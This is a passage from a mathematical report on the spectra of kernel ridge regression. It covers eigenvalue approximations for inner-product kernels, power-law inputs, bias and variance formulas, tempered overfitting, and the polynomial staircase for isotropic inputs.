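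In the example, x_j² = s_j + s_j(z_j² − 1), so B differs from the identity only by the entries 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 in the column for the constant. This column of corrections has length √0.46 ≈ 0.68, which keeps every ratio of exact to approximate eigenvalue between 0.51 and 1.95. The actual ratios run from 0.66 to 1.73. (An appendix remark by Wortsman and Loureiro gives the products as the exact eigenvalues, but this example rules that out.)

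The length 0.68 is √Tr(Σ²). In August 2026, Rizzi and colleagues showed that for any fixed degree, B differs from the identity by at most a constant times √Tr(Σ²) in spectral norm. If Tr(Σ²) goes to zero while Tr(Σ) = 1, the bounds therefore become an equality:

λ_β = h_m·m!·s^β·(1 + o(1)).

With 100 input directions of equal variance, √Tr(Σ²) is 0.1, and every eigenvalue of the same quadratic kernel lies within 11% of the formula.

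Both proofs require positive coefficients h_m for every degree up to D. Without them the formula can fail, as it does for the kernel ⟨x, x'⟩². With 100 equal variances, the formula predicts an eigenvalue of 0.0002 for all 5,050 quadratic monomials, but the function ‖x‖² has eigenvalue 0.0102. This eigenvalue is larger because the mean of ‖x‖² contributes a constant function, and the kernel has no constant term to dominate that contribution. Wortsman and Loureiro state one of their results for single powers ⟨x, x'⟩^D, where the same effect can make a few eigenvalues much larger than predicted.

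Truncating the Taylor series extends the bounds to kernels with infinitely many terms. The cutoff degree D must be high enough that the remainder is small compared with the eigenvalue being bounded. When Tr(Σ²) falls like a power of 1/d, a fixed D is enough for all monomials of a given degree. Otherwise, smaller eigenvalues require a larger D, and their bounds may be looser because the constants depend on D.

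### The effective dimension of the inputs

The effective ranks r_0 and R_0 can also be computed for the input covariance Σ, where they summarise how many input directions matter. The effective dimension is r_0(Σ) = Tr(Σ)/s_1, where s_1 is the largest variance, and the participation ratio is R_0(Σ) = Tr(Σ)²/Tr(Σ²). With Tr(Σ) = 1, s_1 = 1/r_0(Σ) and Tr(Σ²) = 1/R_0(Σ). The formula for the kernel's eigenvalues is therefore asymptotically exact when the participation ratio tends to infinity.

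For a power law s_j ∝ j^(-α), they grow as follows.

| α | Growth of r_0(Σ) | Growth of R_0(Σ) | r_0(Σ) at d = 10,000 | R_0(Σ) at d = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | d | d | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.25 | d^(3/4) | d | 1,333 | 8,944 |
| 0.5 | d^(1/2) | d/ln d | 199 | 4,028 |
| 0.75 | d^(1/4) | d^(1/2) | 37 | 516 |
| 1 | ln d | (ln d)² | 9.8 | 58 |
| 2 | bounded | bounded | 1.6 | 2.5 |

For α < 1, r_0(Σ) is about d^(1−α)/(1−α). The participation ratio is proportional to d for α < 1/2 and to d^(2−2α) for 1/2 < α < 1. Its scaling changes at α = 1/2, unlike that of r_0(Σ), because the sum of j^(−2α) grows with d below 1/2 and converges above it.

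The inner product of two independent inputs has standard deviation √Tr(Σ²), so its scaling with d also changes at α = 1/2. Wortsman and Loureiro note that when α < 1/2, all coordinates contribute to its size, which is of order d^(-1/2), as it is for equal variances. When α is between 1/2 and 1, a few leading coordinates determine its size, which is of order 1/r_0(Σ).

By this measure, the sharp version of the formula applies for every α up to 1. At α = 1, √Tr(Σ²) falls only as 1/ln d, so the approximation improves very slowly. For α above 1, Tr(Σ²) tends to a positive constant, and only the bounds with constant factors still hold.

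### Equal variances give flat steps

If all input variances are 1/d, every monomial of degree m has the same approximate eigenvalue, h_m·m!·d^(-m). The sorted eigenvalues therefore fall in steps, with about d^m/m! eigenvalues in the step for degree m. For example, the exponential kernel with d = 100 has one eigenvalue near 1, for the constant, followed by 100 of about 0.01, 5,050 of about 0.0001 and 171,700 of about 0.000001.

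Each step contributes about h_m to the total variance of the features, because its height is about h_m divided by its width. The steps of degree two and above therefore contribute h_2 + h_3 + … in total, which is the implicit ridge γ of the linear approximation.

### Between 0 and 1, the steps tilt and some gaps close

For a power law with α between 0 and 1, the eigenvalues of degree m are no longer equal. The largest, which belongs to x_1^m, rises to order r_0(Σ)^(-m), or d^(-m(1−α)). The smallest, which belongs to x_d^m, stays at order d^(-m).

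The next table applies the formula to the exponential kernel with d = 100 and α = 0.3, where r_0(Σ) is 35.

| Degree | Number of eigenvalues | Largest | Smallest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 2.8 × 10^(-2) | 7.2 × 10^(-3) |
| 2 | 5,050 | 8.1 × 10^(-4) | 5.1 × 10^(-5) |
| 3 | 171,700 | 2.3 × 10^(-5) | 3.7 × 10^(-7) |
| 4 | 4,421,275 | 6.6 × 10^(-7) | 2.6 × 10^(-9) |

The smallest linear eigenvalue is 8.8 times the largest quadratic one, and the smallest quadratic eigenvalue is 2.2 times the largest cubic one. Degrees three and four overlap. For this kernel, the ratio across the boundary between degrees m and m + 1 is

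s_d^m/s_1^(m+1) = r_0(Σ)·d^(-αm),

so each boundary has a gap smaller than the last by a factor of d^α. As d grows, the gap survives only if

α < 1/(m+1).

With α = 0.3, this allows gaps after degrees one and two. Above α = 1/2, the only gap is the one that separates the constant. Only equal variances give a gap at every degree.

Within a single degree, Wortsman and Loureiro find that the i-th largest eigenvalue is of order i^(-α)/r_0(Σ)^m, up to logarithmic factors. On a plot with logarithmic axes, each flat step becomes a line that falls with the same exponent α as the input eigenvalues. Past the last gap, they sort the eigenvalues by size instead of degree. About d^(j+1) of them lie between d^(-(j+1)) and d^(-j), again up to logarithmic factors.

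Even when a gap between degrees closes, most eigenvalues of degree m remain near d^(-m), because most monomials of that degree are products of coordinates with high indices. For the exponential kernel with d = 100 and α = 0.7, where no gap should survive, only 3 of the 5,050 quadratic eigenvalues exceed the smallest linear one. The ordered spectrum still drops steeply, from 0.0038 at the 104th eigenvalue to 0.0006 at the 200th, whereas a power law with exponent 0.7 would fall by a factor of only 1.6 over the same range. For every α below 1, counting monomials in this way gives a drop by a factor of order r_0(Σ), up to logarithms, near the index d^m. These drops affect how the error depends on the sample size.

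### Above 1, the kernel inherits the exponent

For α > 1, the effective dimension converges to the constant ζ(α) = Σ_j j^(-α), so moving up one degree shrinks the eigenvalues by only a constant factor. For example, the monomials x_1x_j have eigenvalues proportional to s_1s_j, which repeat the whole input spectrum at a slightly smaller scale. The steps in the spectrum disappear, but this leaves open whether the large number of monomials slows the decay.

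It does so only by logarithms, as one can see by counting. Write a monomial of degree m as a product of coordinates with indices i_1 ≤ i_2 ≤ … ≤ i_m. Up to a constant, its eigenvalue is (i_1·i_2⋯i_m)^(-α). This is at least ε when

i_1·i_2⋯i_m ≤ L, with L proportional to ε^(-1/α).

For m = 1 there are L such monomials. For m = 2, fixing the smaller index leaves about L/i_1 choices for the other, and summing over i_1 gives about (L/2)·ln L pairs. Each further index adds one more factor of ln L, so the count is of order L·(ln L)^(m−1). Setting this count equal to i and solving for ε gives

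λ_i of order ((ln i)^(m−1)/i)^α.

So the kernel exponent p equals the input exponent α, up to logarithmic factors. In a polynomial kernel, the largest of these factors comes from the highest degree, D. The classical theory assumes a power law for the kernel eigenvalues, but here it follows from the power law of the inputs.

The logarithms can still be noticeable over a realistic range. There are 246 pairs of indices with a product of at most 100, and 46,884 with a product of at most 10,000. Between the 246th and 46,884th positions, the quadratic eigenvalues therefore fall by a factor of 100^α, an average exponent of 0.88α. Fitting a straight line to a measured kernel spectrum on logarithmic axes would underestimate α.

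### The same law for random features

Paquette, Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model*, reach the same exponent for a finite model closer to a neural network. The model has N features f(⟨w_i, x⟩), where the weight vectors w_i are random and fixed and f is a polynomial of degree D. Averaging the products f(⟨w_i, x⟩)·f(⟨w_i, x'⟩) over the N features gives a kernel with at most N nonzero eigenvalues. To get them, divide by N the nonzero eigenvalues of the N × N matrix of the features' second moments under the input distribution.

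For α > 1 with Gaussian inputs and weights, Paquette and colleagues prove that the j-th eigenvalue is of order

((ln(j+1))^(D−1)/j)^α

for all j up to a constant times N/(ln N)^(D+1). The remaining eigenvalues follow j^(-α) up to powers of the logarithm. Both statements hold with probability approaching 1 as N grows. The power of the logarithm is the one from the counting argument, and it depends on the index j. The bounds of Wortsman and Loureiro contain an unspecified power of ln d instead, which is less precise for the leading eigenvalues.

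The proof sorts the products of input variances by size and splits them into a leading block, slightly smaller than N, and further blocks that double in size. On the leading block, the random weights change each eigenvalue by a factor between 1/2 and 3/2. The later blocks together add at most a constant times the smallest eigenvalue of the leading block. For D ≥ 2, the lower bounds also require the number of input directions, d, to be at least N^(1/D+ε) for some fixed ε > 0, so that the roughly d^D monomials outnumber the features. The theorem covers only α > 1, so it has no counterpart to the steps and gaps.

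### Unknown eigenfunctions and other input distributions

The error also depends on how the target divides among the kernel's eigenfunctions, which are unknown for a general inner-product kernel. They differ from the Hermite polynomials; in the three-dimensional example, the top eigenfunction has 79% of its mean square on the constant and 20% on z_1² − 1. A matrix B close to the identity constrains the eigenvalues more tightly than the eigenfunctions, because a slight change can mix eigenfunctions whose eigenvalues are nearly equal.

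The exponential kernel is an exception. It is a product of one-dimensional kernels, each of which has an exact solution for Gaussian inputs, provided that every s_j is below 1/2. The eigenvalues are

λ_β = Π_j √(t_j/s_j)·t_j^(β_j), with t_j = (1 − √(1−4s_j²))/(2s_j) ≈ s_j + s_j³,

so the simple product of variances is correct except for small shifts. The eigenfunctions are Hermite polynomials in rescaled coordinates, multiplied by factors exp(t_j·x_j²/2). The formula also confirms that an infinite Taylor series need not change the inherited exponent: as d → ∞ with α > 1, the sum of λ_β^q over all β stays finite exactly when q > 1/α.

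For other kernels, Rizzi and colleagues consider the sum of the target's squared coefficients on all eigenfunctions with eigenvalues below a threshold u. They conjecture that, for any u, using Hermite polynomials instead of the eigenfunctions would give asymptotically the same sum. This is weaker than equality of the eigenfunctions but would be enough to calculate the error, and their numerical experiments support it. *Predicting Kernel Regression Learning Curves from Only Raw Data Statistics* (Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar Hermite approximation for real images, and tests of that approximation come later in this report. For their own results on the error, Wortsman and Loureiro avoid the problem by defining a kernel directly through Hermite polynomials.

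The proofs require Gaussian inputs because Hermite polynomials are orthogonal only under that distribution. Wortsman and Loureiro expect their method to extend to light-tailed inputs with independent coordinates, but leave this for future work. The formula would need to change. For instance, if each coordinate takes only the values ±√s_j, then x_j² is constant. In the three-dimensional example, the squares then merge with the constant into one eigenvalue of 1.46, leaving seven eigenvalues instead of ten.

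Dependent coordinates can cause larger changes. Multiplying each input by √2 or zero at random, as before, leaves Σ unchanged. With 100 equal variances and the kernel (1 + ⟨x, x'⟩)², it doubles the mixed quadratic eigenvalues from 0.0002 to 0.0004, but raises one quadratic eigenvalue to about 0.01, because ‖x‖² now varies strongly from input to input. That is half of a typical linear eigenvalue (0.02), so here the covariance alone does not determine even the order of magnitude of the spectrum.

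## How the kernel's eigenvalues fix the error

If the features of a kernel were independent, its eigenvalues λ_i and the target's coefficients f_i would determine the error of ridgeless regression almost exactly. They would do so through the effective ridge ν, which for the ridgeless fit solves

n = df1(ν), with df1(ν) = Σ_i λ_i/(λ_i + ν).

Each term of the sum lies between 0 and 1. It is close to 1 if λ_i is well above ν, close to 0 if λ_i is well below ν, and exactly 1/2 if the two are equal. The sum, which statisticians call the degrees of freedom, therefore counts the directions whose eigenvalues are above the threshold ν, with those near it counted as fractions. Raising ν lowers the sum, so the equation has exactly one solution whenever the kernel has more than n nonzero eigenvalues. With more samples, the threshold falls and the fit begins to capture directions with smaller eigenvalues.

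### Why the learned fractions add up to n

To see where the equation comes from, take a target that consists of a single eigenfunction e_i, with noise-free labels. The label vector is then z_i, the values of e_i at the training inputs. Inserting it into the closed form of the fit gives a function whose coefficient on e_i is

L_i = λ_i·z_iᵀK(X,X)^(-1)z_i.

The fit recovers a fraction λ_i z_iᵀK(X,X)^(-1)z_i of e_i. Because K(X,X) = Σ_i λ_i z_i z_iᵀ, these fractions sum to the trace of K(X,X)^(-1)K(X,X), which is n. This step needs no assumption about the features. Each sample therefore adds one to the total, whatever the kernel, and the eigenvalues affect only how the total is divided among the e_i.

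Working out that division does need an assumption. Take direction i out of the kernel matrix and call the rest K_{-i}. The formula for the inverse after a rank-one change gives

L_i = λ_i u_i/(1 + λ_i u_i), with u_i = z_iᵀK_{-i}^(-1)z_i.

If z_i is independent of the other features, u_i is close to the trace of K_{-i}^(-1). Putting one direction back hardly changes this trace, so all the u_i are close to one common number. Writing this number as 1/ν turns L_i into λ_i/(λ_i + ν), and the condition that the L_i add up to n becomes the equation for ν. With an explicit ridge ρ, the L_i would add up to less than n, and the equation would be n = df1(ν) + ρ/ν.

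For λ_i = i^(-2), the sum has a closed form, and the solution is ν = π²/(2n+1)² up to an exponentially small error. With ten samples, ν is about 0.022, and the fit recovers 98% of e_1, 48% of e_7, 31% of e_10 and 10% of e_20. The first ten directions account for 6.2 of the ten units, and the other 3.8 are spread thinly over the later directions.

### From the threshold to bias and variance

Cheng and Montanari (2022), in *Dimension free ridge regression*, describe a simpler problem with the same error. Suppose we could observe each coefficient f_i directly, with independent noise of variance ω²/n, and estimated it by multiplying the observation by L_i. The average squared error in direction i would be f_i²(1−L_i)² + L_i²ω²/n. With df2 = Σ_i L_i², the excess risk would be

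R = Σ_i f_i²(1−L_i)² + ω²·df2/n.

The noise level ω² is larger than σ². When the fit estimates one coefficient, its errors in all the others disturb the labels too, and the total size of those errors is R itself. So ω² = σ² + R. Inserting this and solving for R gives the bias and variance formulas used in earlier sections:

B = Σ_i f_i²·(ν/(λ_i + ν))² / (1 − df2/n),

V = σ²·df2/(n − df2).

Without an explicit ridge, n − df2 equals Σ_i L_i(1−L_i). Only directions close to the threshold contribute much to this sum, because L_i(1−L_i) is small when L_i is near 0 or 1. The variance is therefore small when the fit partially learns a great many directions. It is large when the eigenvalues drop so steeply that the fit learns almost every direction either fully or not at all. In the example with ten samples, df2 is 4.75 and the variance is 0.90σ².

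Several groups derived these formulas for kernels at about the same time. As Mallinar and colleagues record, Bordelon and co-authors (2020) approximated the problem by a partial differential equation, and Canatar and co-authors (2021) used the replica method, a technique from statistical physics. Jacot and co-authors (2020) used random matrix theory. Simon and co-authors (2021) used an argument in the style of the cavity method from physics, which, like the derivation above, compares a system with and without one of its parts. All four derivations treat the eigenfunctions as if they were structureless Gaussian variables.

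Cheng and Montanari contributed a proof with explicit error bounds. They bound the relative error, whereas earlier proofs covered the proportional regime and allowed a small additive error, which is uninformative when the risk itself goes to zero. They also allow infinitely many features, provided the features are either independent with light tails or satisfy a concentration property that permits some dependence. In the ridgeless case, the error bound contains the square of the factor n/(n − df2). This factor stays bounded for power-law eigenvalues, and the relative error of the variance formula goes to zero, but for exponentially decaying eigenvalues it grows like n and the theorem does not apply.

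Misiakiewicz and Saeed (2024) also prove non-asymptotic versions. According to *A Comprehensive Analysis on the Learning Curve in Kernel Ridge Regression*, by Cheng, Lucchi and colleagues, Misiakiewicz and Saeed replace independence with concentration and hypercontractivity, which bounds the higher moments of the eigenfunctions by their second moments. But their result implicitly requires a ridge above some positive level.

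### Power-law eigenvalues leave an error of σ²(p − 1)

For λ_i = i^(-p) with p > 1, we can replace the sum over i by an integral:

df1(ν) = Σ_i 1/(1 + νi^p) ≈ ∫_0^∞ dx/(1 + νx^p) = C_p·ν^(-1/p), with C_p = (π/p)/sin(π/p).

The terms decrease with i, so the sum and the integral differ by at most 1, which is negligible next to n. Setting the result equal to n gives

ν ≈ (C_p/n)^p.

The threshold thus falls at the same rate as the n-th eigenvalue.

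A derivative gives df2. Differentiating λ_i/(λ_i + ν) with respect to ν and multiplying by −ν gives λ_iν/(λ_i + ν)², which is L_i(1−L_i). Summing over i,

−ν·df1′(ν) = df1(ν) − df2(ν).

Since df1 is proportional to ν^(-1/p), the left-hand side is df1/p. Therefore

df2 = (1 − 1/p)·df1 = (1 − 1/p)·n,

V = σ²·(1 − 1/p)/(1/p) = σ²(p − 1).

Mallinar and colleagues obtained this limit by computing df1 and df2 as separate integrals. Complicated factors cancelled at the end, so they suspected there was a simpler derivation. Using the derivative is simpler because it doesn't require the value of C_p.

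The variance approaches this limit quickly. For p = 2 it is σ²(2n−1)/(2n+1), which is within 1% of σ² at n = 100. Mallinar and colleagues ran simulations with 10,000 independent Gaussian features and 1,024 samples, and found that the test error was close to pσ² over a range of exponents. This test error includes the noise in the fresh labels.

### How fast the threshold falls determines the type of overfitting

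The same derivative works for any spectrum. Differentiating n = df1(ν) gives

n/(n − df2) = −d(ln ν)/d(ln n).

The left-hand side is E_0, the factor that multiplies the noise variance in the test error. The right-hand side is the negative of the slope of the threshold against the sample size on log-log axes. If doubling the sample roughly halves the threshold, E_0 is close to 1 and fitting the noise adds almost no error.

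For a fixed spectrum with a finite sum, ν goes to zero as n grows, so the fit eventually learns every direction with a positive eigenvalue and the bias vanishes. In the limit, only the noise contributes to the error, and the factor alone separates the three kinds of overfitting. To leading order, the factor behaves as follows:

| Eigenvalues | Threshold ν | Factor on the noise variance | Overfitting |
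|---|---|---|---|
| i^(-1)·ln^(-b)(i), b > 1 | 1/((b−1)·n·ln^(b−1)(n)) | 1 + (b−1)/ln n | benign |
| i^(-p), p > 1 | (C_p/n)^p | p | tempered |
| i^(-ln i) | n^(-ln n) | 2·ln n | catastrophic |
| e^(-ai) | e^(-an) | an | catastrophic |

Mallinar and colleagues assume the error formula holds. They then prove the limits in the first three rows and show that any spectrum that decays at least as steeply as the third is catastrophic. For a power law, the excess risk is 0.1σ² at p = 1.1 and 2σ² at p = 3. Overfitting is nearly benign when p is close to 1, but the excess risk does not vanish for any p above 1.

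The factor grows at very different rates in the two catastrophic rows. For i^(-ln i), which decays faster than any power, it is only about 14 at n = 1,000 and 28 at n = 1,000,000. For e^(-i), it is already about 1,000 at n = 1,000. A slowly diverging error would be hard to tell from a tempered one in an experiment.

Any fixed positive ridge ρ makes all these spectra benign, because it keeps ν at or above ρ/n. Mallinar and colleagues point out that even an interpolating fit can get the same benefit. If we add ρ to K(x, x') only when x and x' are the same point, the kernel matrix gains the term ρI, so predictions at new inputs are those of ridge regression with the original kernel. This kernel is discontinuous, but a smooth nonlinear kernel in high dimension approximates its behavior through the implicit ridge γ.

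### Noise-free labels, and when the noise takes over

Without label noise only the bias remains, and its rate depends on the target as well as the kernel. Cui, Loureiro and colleagues (2021), in *Generalization Error Rates in Kernel Regression*, assume a power law for both. In the notation used here, let λ_i = i^(-p) and

f_i² = i^(-(1+q)), with q > 0.

A larger q means a smoother target, with more of its variance in the leading directions. The target belongs to the RKHS if q > p.

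The threshold is near the n-th eigenvalue, so the fit misses most of the target beyond direction n. This part has a variance of order n^(-q). In the earlier directions it misses a fraction of about ν/λ_i, which contributes

ν²·Σ_{i≤n} i^(2p−1−q).

If q < 2p, the last terms dominate this sum and the contribution is again of order n^(-q). If q > 2p, the sum converges and the contribution is of order ν², or n^(-2p). The bias is therefore of order

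n^(-min(q, 2p)).

The limit at 2p comes from the leading directions. Even when the target is e_1, the fit misses a fraction of order n^(-p) of its coefficient, which contributes a squared error of order n^(-2p). Making the target smoother than q = 2p therefore doesn't improve the rate. The error still vanishes for a target outside the RKHS, as long as the labels are free of noise.

With noise, the total error for weak or zero ridge is of order n^(-min(q, 2p)) + σ². It falls at the noise-free rate at first and then levels off, at a sample size of order

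σ^(-2/min(q, 2p)).

When f_i² = λ_i, the bias formula simplifies to B = nν, which makes this easy to illustrate numerically. The next table uses a noise variance of 0.01 and λ_i = i^(-2), so q = 1 and the target lies outside the RKHS. The last column adds a ridge of ρ = 0.01 to the kernel matrix, the best value for this target according to the same formulas.

| n | Bias, no ridge | Variance, no ridge | Excess risk, no ridge | Excess risk, ridge 0.01 |
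|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.224 | 0.009 | 0.233 | 0.232 |
| 100 | 0.024 | 0.010 | 0.034 | 0.032 |
| 1,000 | 0.0025 | 0.010 | 0.012 | 0.0063 |
| 10,000 | 0.0002 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.0017 |

Bias and variance are equal near n = 247. Well below this size, the ridge makes almost no difference, and the error behaves as if the data had no noise. Well above it, the ridgeless error stays at σ² while the error of the ridge fit keeps falling, eventually like n^(-1/2). Cui and colleagues find that, in general, the error with the best ridge falls like n^(-m) for small samples and like n^(-m/(1+m)) for large ones, where m = min(q, 2p).

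Classical theory gave the slower of these two rates, while papers from around 2020 reported the faster one, supported by simulations. One of those papers attributed the gap to the difference between a typical and a worst case. Cui and colleagues resolved the disagreement by showing that both rates occur in the same problem. The rates differed because the newer papers had used noise-free labels, while the older theory had assumed noise. If the noise is weak, the slower rate may set in only at sample sizes larger than those available in practice.

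Their derivation is not fully rigorous, because they let the number of features go to infinity before n, and the theorem they start from does not cover that order. Cheng and Montanari's proof allows infinitely many features, but its bias result requires Σ_i f_i²/λ_i² to be finite. In the power-law case this condition becomes q > 2p, which excludes every target whose rate depends on q. Cheng and Montanari believe the condition is an artefact of their method. For independent light-tailed features, Cheng and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds that both scale as n^(-min(q, 2p)), up to constants.

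### What changes when the features depend on each other

The derivation of ν assumed independent features, but kernel features are generally dependent and can have very heavy tails. *Generalization in Kernel Regression Under Realistic Assumptions* (Barzilai and Shamir, 2023) gives an example with standard Gaussian inputs on the line and the Gaussian kernel exp(−(3/8)(x−x')²). Every e_i has a mean square of 1, but the third moment of |e_i(x)| grows exponentially with i, so the theorems for light-tailed features do not apply even in this textbook case.

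We can measure the inaccuracy the assumption introduces for the kernel min(x, x') with inputs uniform on [0, 1]. Its eigenfunctions are the sine waves √2·sin((i−½)πx), and its eigenvalues are 1/((i−½)π)², so p = 2 and the formula gives a variance of σ². The actual fit joins the origin and the training points by straight lines and stays constant after the last point. At a fraction t of the way between two neighbouring training inputs, the noise in the prediction has variance ((1−t)² + t²)σ², which averages to 2σ²/3 over t. The average variance including the two end pieces is also exactly 2σ²/3 for every n, so the formula's value is 50% too high.

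The formula errs in the other direction for the bias, giving a value that is too low. If the target is a random path of Brownian motion, its squared coefficients average λ_i and the formula gives 1/(4n), while the straight-line fit has an average bias of about 1/(3n). So in this example the formulas give the correct rates for both parts of the error, with constants off by a third to a half.

With a large enough ridge, dependence between the features seems to matter less. Cheng and colleagues compared the sine features of this kernel with independent Gaussian features and independent random signs, for n between 100 and 1,000 and a ridge ρ with ρ/n at least of order λ_n. The three sets of features gave matching curves. For two ridge strengths, the fitted slopes of the variance were −1.00 and −0.51, in agreement with the theoretical −1 and −1/2. Cheng and colleagues also prove the same upper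 bounds for dependent and independent features in this setting. Without a ridge, their bounds for dependent features are weaker.

The difficulty is the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix. In their earlier paper on the eigenspectrum, Cheng and colleagues prove that for independent light-tailed features and power-law eigenvalue decay, this eigenvalue is at least a constant times nλ_n. The excess risk then stays between two positive constants. For Gaussian features and exponential decay, the smallest eigenvalue is only of order λ_n, smaller by a factor of n. They prove that the excess risk then grows at least in proportion to n, which covers the case Cheng and Montanari's theorem leaves out.

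If the features depend on each other, the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix can be far below nλ_n, even when the λ_i decay as a power law. This need not cause a large error. For the kernel min(x, x'), the smallest eigenvalue is at most half the distance between the two closest inputs. At n = 1,000 that bound is typically about 10^(-6), whereas nλ_n is about 10^(-4). If two inputs that close together have different labels, the fitted function joins them with a very steep line, but the line is too short to add much to the average error. Cheng and colleagues also observed the smallest eigenvalue collapse while the test error stayed bounded, for the Laplace kernel with one-dimensional Gaussian inputs.

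Barzilai and Shamir prove a bound that allows any dependence between the features. They require instead that the features have a comparable size at every input. In particular, the tail sum Σ_{i>k} λ_i e_i(x)² must stay within constant factors of its average τ_k for all x. For a power law, the variance is then at most of order

σ²·n^(2(p−1)),

up to logarithms. This is a weak bound unless p is close to 1. At n = 1,000 the power of n is about 4 for p = 1.1, but 1,000 for p = 1.5. It comes from the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of the tail matrix A_k, which Barzilai and Shamir can only bound by n^(p−1) up to logarithms. If this ratio stayed constant, the variance would be bounded up to logarithms, as it is for Gaussian features.

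### A power law with a diverging error

Cheng and colleagues give an example in which the variance seems to diverge, using inputs in the unit disk and the neural tangent kernel of a network with one hidden layer. This kernel's eigenvalues decay as a power law, yet the variance grew to the order of 1,000 as n rose from 200 to 1,000. With the Laplace kernel on the same domain, the variance stayed between about 0.40 and 0.45. For the Laplace kernel in two dimensions, p is 3/2, so the formula gives 0.5 when the noise has variance 1. They conclude that the eigenvalues alone cannot guarantee tempered overfitting, and they leave the cause of the difference as an open question.

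The cause may lie in the kernel's definition. The kernel is a function h(⟨x, x'⟩) that is smooth except where the inner product is 1 or −1, which requires both inputs to lie on the edge of the disk. For inputs within 1/2 of the centre, the inner product is at most 1/4 in absolute value, so the Taylor polynomial of degree 20 differs from h by less than 10^(-12). If 1,000 inputs are spread evenly over the disk, about 250 of them lie in this inner region, more than the 231 coefficients of a degree-20 polynomial in two variables. The kernel matrix must then have an eigenvalue below about 10^(-10). Near the centre, this kernel is about as smooth as a Gaussian kernel and should overfit just as badly, while the power law reflects its behaviour near the edge.

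This argument also shows that the example violates Barzilai and Shamir's assumption. Under that assumption and a power law, their lower bound on the smallest eigenvalue falls like a power of n, whereas here the eigenvalue falls roughly exponentially in √n. Cheng and colleagues cite the example as proof that a growing bound is unavoidable for dependent features, but it does not prove this for features of comparable size at every input. Barzilai and Shamir plot a similar case, a kernel from a random three-layer network, whose median variance also appears to diverge. Its inputs also come from the disk, so their lengths vary widely.

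### Which conclusions carry over to real kernels

The rates for independent features carry over best when there is no noise. For targets with p ≤ q ≤ 2p, Cheng and colleagues prove that the bias of the ridgeless fit is of order n^(-q) under Barzilai and Shamir's assumption, the same as for independent features. For q > 2p they prove an upper bound of n^(-2p). For rougher targets, outside the RKHS, Barzilai and Shamir's bound is of order n^(-(q−3(p−1))) up to logarithms. This bound does not decay once p reaches 3/2, and it is unknown whether the true rate is also slower than n^(-q).

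The limit σ²(p − 1) is best treated as an estimate. It was 50% too high for min(x, x') and too high by somewhat less for the Laplace kernel on the disk, but overfitting was tempered in both cases, as the formula predicts. A power law in the eigenvalues is not enough to conclude that overfitting is tempered. One also has to check that the weak features are of similar size at all inputs, which cannot be determined from the eigenvalues.

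## Isotropic inputs when samples grow as a power of the dimension

When the inputs have no preferred direction, the kernel's eigenfunctions have an explicit form, and one can prove the formulas for bias and variance even though the features depend on each other. Take inputs uniform on the sphere of radius √d and a kernel h(⟨x, x'⟩/d) whose Taylor coefficients h_m are all positive. Its eigenfunctions are the spherical harmonics. Those of degree m are the degree-m polynomials on the sphere that are orthogonal to all polynomials of lower degree. There are

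B_m = ((2m+d−2)/m) · (m+d−3 choose m−1) ≈ d^m/m!

of them, and by symmetry they all share one eigenvalue, about h_m/B_m, so the spectrum has the same flat steps as for Gaussian inputs with equal variances. If n ≈ d^κ with κ between two integers ℓ and ℓ+1, then n is far above B_ℓ and far below B_(ℓ+1), and the threshold ν lies in the gap between two steps.

### The staircase

In the equation n = df1(ν), the degrees up to ℓ contribute at most about d^ℓ, which is negligible next to n. The higher degrees have eigenvalues far below ν and contribute their total variance divided by ν. This gives

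ν ≈ γ_ℓ/n, with γ_ℓ = h_(ℓ+1) + h_(ℓ+2) + …,

where γ_1 is the implicit ridge γ of the proportional regime. The fit recovers a fraction

1/(1 + γ_ℓB_m/(h_m n))

of each degree-m coefficient. As d grows, this fraction tends to 1 for m ≤ ℓ and to 0 for m > ℓ.

Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2019), in *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension*, proved the corresponding result for the error. If n lies between d^(ℓ+δ) and d^(ℓ+1−δ) for some fixed δ > 0, the excess risk of kernel ridge regression converges to the variance of the part of f* above degree ℓ. *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* (2023) states this for every ridge from zero up to a positive constant, which includes the ridgeless fit. Plotted against log n/log d, the error is a staircase that drops at each integer, where the next degree of the target becomes learnable. If h_m = 0 for some degree m, the drop for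 that degree may never occur, however large the sample.

No other choice of coefficients would help, since Ghorbani and colleagues prove that every function of the form Σ_i a_i K(x_i, ·) misses the part above degree ℓ, even if the a_i are chosen with knowledge of the target. For a target of pure degree m, a symmetry argument shows why. The n functions K(x_i, ·) span a space of dimension at most n. Rotating all the inputs together rotates this space without changing its probability, so on average the space captures the same fraction of every degree-m harmonic's variance. That fraction is at most n/B_m, and it applies to the target too. For example, x_1³ − 3x_1 is almost purely cubic, and in 100 dimensions there are 171,600 cubic harmonics. With 10,000 samples, no kernel method of this type can explain more than about 6% of this function's variance on average.

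The steps are less sharp at moderate d. For the kernel exp(⟨x, x'⟩/d) with d = 100 and n = 1,000, so that κ = 1.5, the formulas give recovered fractions of 93% for linear coefficients, 12% for quadratic ones and 0.1% for cubic ones.

The staircase also applies to fully connected networks of any depth in the infinite-width limit, because their neural tangent kernels are rotation-invariant. Trained networks outside that limit can do better. A single-neuron target, σ(⟨w, x⟩), generally has components of every degree, so a kernel method fails to learn part of it at every κ. Ghorbani and colleagues cite an earlier proof that gradient descent on a single neuron learns such a target efficiently.

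### How the higher degrees become a ridge

The proof in *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* splits the kernel matrix by degree. Let Y_m be the n × B_m matrix of degree-m harmonics evaluated at the training inputs. For m ≤ ℓ there are many more samples than harmonics, so Y_mᵀY_m/n is close to the identity. Together, these degrees give a matrix of rank about d^ℓ/ℓ!, whose nonzero eigenvalues are at least of order n/d^ℓ and therefore diverge. For m > ℓ there are more harmonics than samples, so Y_mY_mᵀ/B_m is close to the identity, and the higher degrees sum to approximately γ_ℓ·I.

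The fit is therefore close to a ridge fit plus a spike at each training input, as in the proportional regime, but the ridge fit is now a polynomial of degree ℓ. The mean square of the spikes on new inputs is at most of order n/d^(ℓ+1), so it vanishes.

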